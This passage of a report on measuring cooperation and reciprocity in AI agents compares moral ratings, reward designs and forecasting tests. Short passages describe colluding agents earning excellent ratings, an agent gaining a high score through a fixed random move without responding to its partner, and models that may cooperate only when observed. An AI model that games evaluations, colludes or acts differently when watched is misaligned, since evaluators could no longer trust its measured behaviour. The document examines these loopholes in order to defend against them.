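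*Calculate Morality Metrics*, a documentation page for the open-source Axelrod library, calculates both ratings for a small tournament. Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all get an eigenjesus rating of 0.58, and always-defect gets 0. The eigenmoses ratings are 0.37 for always-cooperate, 0.60 for both tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and −0.37 for always-defect. Solving the equations by hand gives the same values.

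Here are the ratings for a group that includes G and V, calculated from long-run cooperation rates, with each agent also playing a copy of itself.

| Agent | Gap index | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 0 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| V | 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.12 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | −0.36 |

Both ratings put G far above V. They differ on how G compares with tit-for-tat, which forgives less, and on whether always-cooperate ranks first. Aaronson reports a similar difference in Singer-Clark's larger tournament. Always-cooperate came first on eigenjesus but below the median on eigenmoses. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after a second defection, came first on eigenmoses.

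The ratings aren't ready for use in safety reports. They don't account for who defected first or, as Molnar and colleagues add, for noise. In the most worrying case, which Aaronson himself gives, 98% of players are nice to one another and cruel to the other 2%, who are nice among themselves and cruel in return. Both ratings then rate the majority as nearly perfect and the minority as nearly evil. A group of colluding agents could get excellent scores in the same way. Aaronson concludes that choosing a rating "is itself a moral judgment".

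The good-partner rating, a simpler measure from the same family, separates G from V without this algebra. The rating, which Singh and colleagues also adopt, is the share of games in which a player cooperated at least as often as its partner. In the long run, G meets this condition with every partner, while V cooperates less often than its partner unless neither cooperates at all. But the rating ignores the size of the difference, so always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both score 1 in the library's example.

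The same choices arise when developers turn moral ideas into rewards for learning agents. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple agents that saw only the previous round and learned over 10,000 rounds. A "deontological" agent lost 5 points whenever it defected against an opponent who had just cooperated, and got nothing otherwise. A "kindness" agent got 5 points for every act of cooperation. A "utilitarian" agent got the sum of both players' game payoffs, and an "equality" agent got a larger reward the closer the two payoffs were.

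Against a partner who cooperates half the time at random, the deontological reward averages 0 per round for G, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, and −1.25 for V. Tennant and colleagues describe the deontological agent as following the norm of conditional cooperation, but the penalty covers only half of that norm. It applies to mistreating a cooperator and not to how the agent treats a defector, so it corresponds to $w = 0$ in the table of weights. The kindness reward averages 3.75 for G and 1.25 for V, and corresponds to $w = 1$ with this partner.

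The equality reward has the original problem too. It is 1 when the players make the same move and 0.4 otherwise, so two V's that defect forever earn as much as two G's that cooperate forever. Like the gap index, it stays the same if we swap the labels C and D. Tennant and colleagues also tried an equal mixture of the equality and kindness rewards, which rewards mutual cooperation more than mutual defection.

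### Training on a single score

A poor score does more damage as a training target than as a description, because training will change the model in whatever way raises the score. A one-point rise in $p$ and a one-point fall in $q$ raise the gap index equally. G already returns every kindness, so it could raise its index only by forgiving less. Cutting its forgiveness from 50% to 10% would raise its index from 0.5 to 0.9, but two copies playing each other would then recover more slowly from mistakes. At the rates Affonso measured, Claude Opus 4.6 could gain another 11.7 points, 4.5 of them by eliminating the little forgiveness it shows.

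Training on the match rate would push harder in one direction, depending on how often the training partners cooperate. If they cooperate in 20% of rounds, a one-point cut in forgiveness raises the match rate four times as much as a one-point rise in $p$.

An agent could learn to score well without responding to its partner. Suppose it picks C or D at random before a ten-round game, plays that move throughout, and faces tit-for-tat. In games where it plays C, all nine of its responses are cooperation following cooperation. In games where it plays D, all nine are defections, one following tit-for-tat's opening C and eight following defections. With equal numbers of the two kinds of game, $p$ is 9/10, $q$ is 0/8 and the index is 0.9, because tit-for-tat copies the agent's moves. Training against partners whose moves don't depend on the agent's would remove this loophole.

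Training rewards that target only one side of reciprocity do not determine how a model behaves on the other. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, reused the penalty for defecting against a cooperator to train a small language model. An unreviewed model card from moralgym, which publishes fine-tuned models, describes training two different starting models with the same settings and a reward that combined the game's own points with a similar penalty. The table gives their cooperation rates after training, as an example of how results may vary with the starting model.

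| Starting model | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both models almost stopped defecting against cooperators, which was the purpose of the penalty. One now plays tit-for-tat, and the other, Mistral, cooperates with nearly everyone. With equal weights, their gap indices are 1 and −0.03 respectively. The game's points favoured defecting after a defection, so Mistral earned less reward than it could have. Perhaps it defected too rarely during training for that behaviour to be reinforced. The evaluation used single moves after invented histories, so it doesn't show how either model would behave over a whole game.

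It is also unclear how far such training carries over to other situations. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games in the 2024 study by Tennant and colleagues were too similar to prove generalisation. A developer who trained on any of the figures in the sample report would face the same objection and would need to keep some of the tests out of training.

### Testing a report by its forecasts

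So far the scores have graded agents. We can also grade the reports, by asking how well someone who has read one can predict the agent's next moves. This needs a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect their best score when they state the probabilities they actually believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0, so lower is better. If the true probability is $\theta$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected score is

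$$\theta(1-f)^2 + (1-\theta)f^2 = \theta(1-\theta) + (f-\theta)^2$$

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest at $f = \theta$, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome can instead reward exaggeration. Someone who believes the probability is 0.75 expects an average error of 0.375 if they report 0.75, but only 0.25 if they report 1.

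Now let forecasters predict G's responses to a partner who cooperates half the time.

| What the forecaster knows | Forecast after cooperation | Forecast after defection | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gap index of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Overall cooperation of 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| $p$ and $q$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The forecaster in the second row thinks the agent is equally likely to be G or V, and so averages their rates. The score is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ after cooperation and $0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125$ after defection, for a mean of 0.1875. The forecaster in the third row has no view on whether the agent is reciprocal. The scores are the same for V, whose overall cooperation rate in the third row is 25%.

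The gap index gives the forecaster half of the improvement that $p$ and $q$ would give, the same as the overall cooperation rate does. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, the index gives about 38% of the improvement. But a forecaster who reads too much into an index of 0.5 and assumes that the agent must be V would predict 0.5 and 0, and score 0.375 on G, much worse than someone who knew nothing.

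About 65 fresh, independent responses would be enough to detect the difference between the second and fourth rows four times out of five. But in a forecasting test, only information about the included situations can improve the score. Knowing $b$ doesn't help if the test has no neutral partners, nor does knowing about punishment if no situation in the test measures it. The evaluator therefore has to include the situations that the safety claims are about, preferably with partners and prompts not used to produce the report.

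### Does the test measure reciprocity?

A report may accurately predict moves in the laboratory and still mislead people about what those moves mean. In a study of language models, Han and colleagues checked whether the move they scored as cooperation helped the other player. It did, since a player's payoff had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the opponent's cooperation and almost none with its own. They add that this doesn't show the models understood the game. Some models may have taken the wrong move to be the cooperative one.

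Han and colleagues also tried to name the strategy behind each ten-round game, choosing among always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. Several of these often prescribe the same moves. For example, an agent that always cooperates with a partner who never defects fits three of the four. The researchers separately recorded the games that fitted one strategy, several or none, and they call the result a resemblance rather than an identification. Reports on reciprocity should do the same when the agent hasn't met both kind and unkind partners.

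Prompts can suggest the answer or hide how unstable it is. Singh and colleagues asked models to pick "cooperate" or "defect", words that suggest which move is the nice one, whereas Affonso used neutral letters. Singh and colleagues also tried several prompts in a pilot and kept the one with the most consistent results. This makes the experiment tidier, but a safety report should include the inconsistency they screened out, because cooperation can change a lot with language and payoff units.

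Models may also behave differently when they think others will see their choices. Jung and colleagues test this in SODE by telling the model in some prompts that future opponents will see its choice, and in others that the choice is anonymous. The measure is again a difference between two cooperation rates. The evaluator should report both rates, because the difference alone can't distinguish an agent that cooperates only in public from one that also cooperates anonymously, but a little less often.

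Affonso found that trust, measured in separate games, varied across models much as cooperation did, but bargaining did not. Models demanded a share of between 0.32 and 0.51 for themselves, whatever their cooperation rate. A high $p$ in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore some evidence that a model will trust a partner, but little evidence that it will ask for less in a negotiation. Affonso notes that nobody has yet tested whether these tendencies carry over to negotiations in ordinary language with real money at stake.

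### The cost of more numbers

Reporting $p$ and $q$ separately takes no more data than reporting the index calculated from them. With 100 responses of each kind, each rate has a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points, while the index's margin can be 14.

The other figures need more data. The sample report takes 800 single decisions: 400 for the four conditional rates, 100 each for neutral partners and opening moves, and 200 for punishment. It also needs some full games for the payoffs. Repeating the decisions in five languages and two payoff scales would bring the total to 8,000. Affonso collected about 33,000 decisions per model on average, though far fewer for the frontier models, so the cost is manageable for a developer or a well-funded evaluator. Someone with a small budget would do better to test one claim properly than to collect ten responses for everything.

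Selective reading is a more serious worry. A report that compares two identical agents on eight independent figures has about a one-in-three chance of showing at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level. A developer could also advertise a high $p$ and leave the punishment results in an appendix. But a single score doesn't prevent selective reporting, since someone can still choose the formula that gives the most flattering result.

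It helps to fix the claims, the figures and the minimums before running the tests, and then to publish the counts for every condition. It also helps to report planned tests that were not completed. Affonso had registered further tests with different cover stories, goals and personality prompts, and states that they were not run at scale.

If a leaderboard has room for only one column, it should show the measure that fits the claim being made. A company worried about its agent exploiting customers could rank models by $p$, and one worried about losing money to hostile agents could rank them by their losses to a partner who always defects. These two rankings put G and V in opposite orders.
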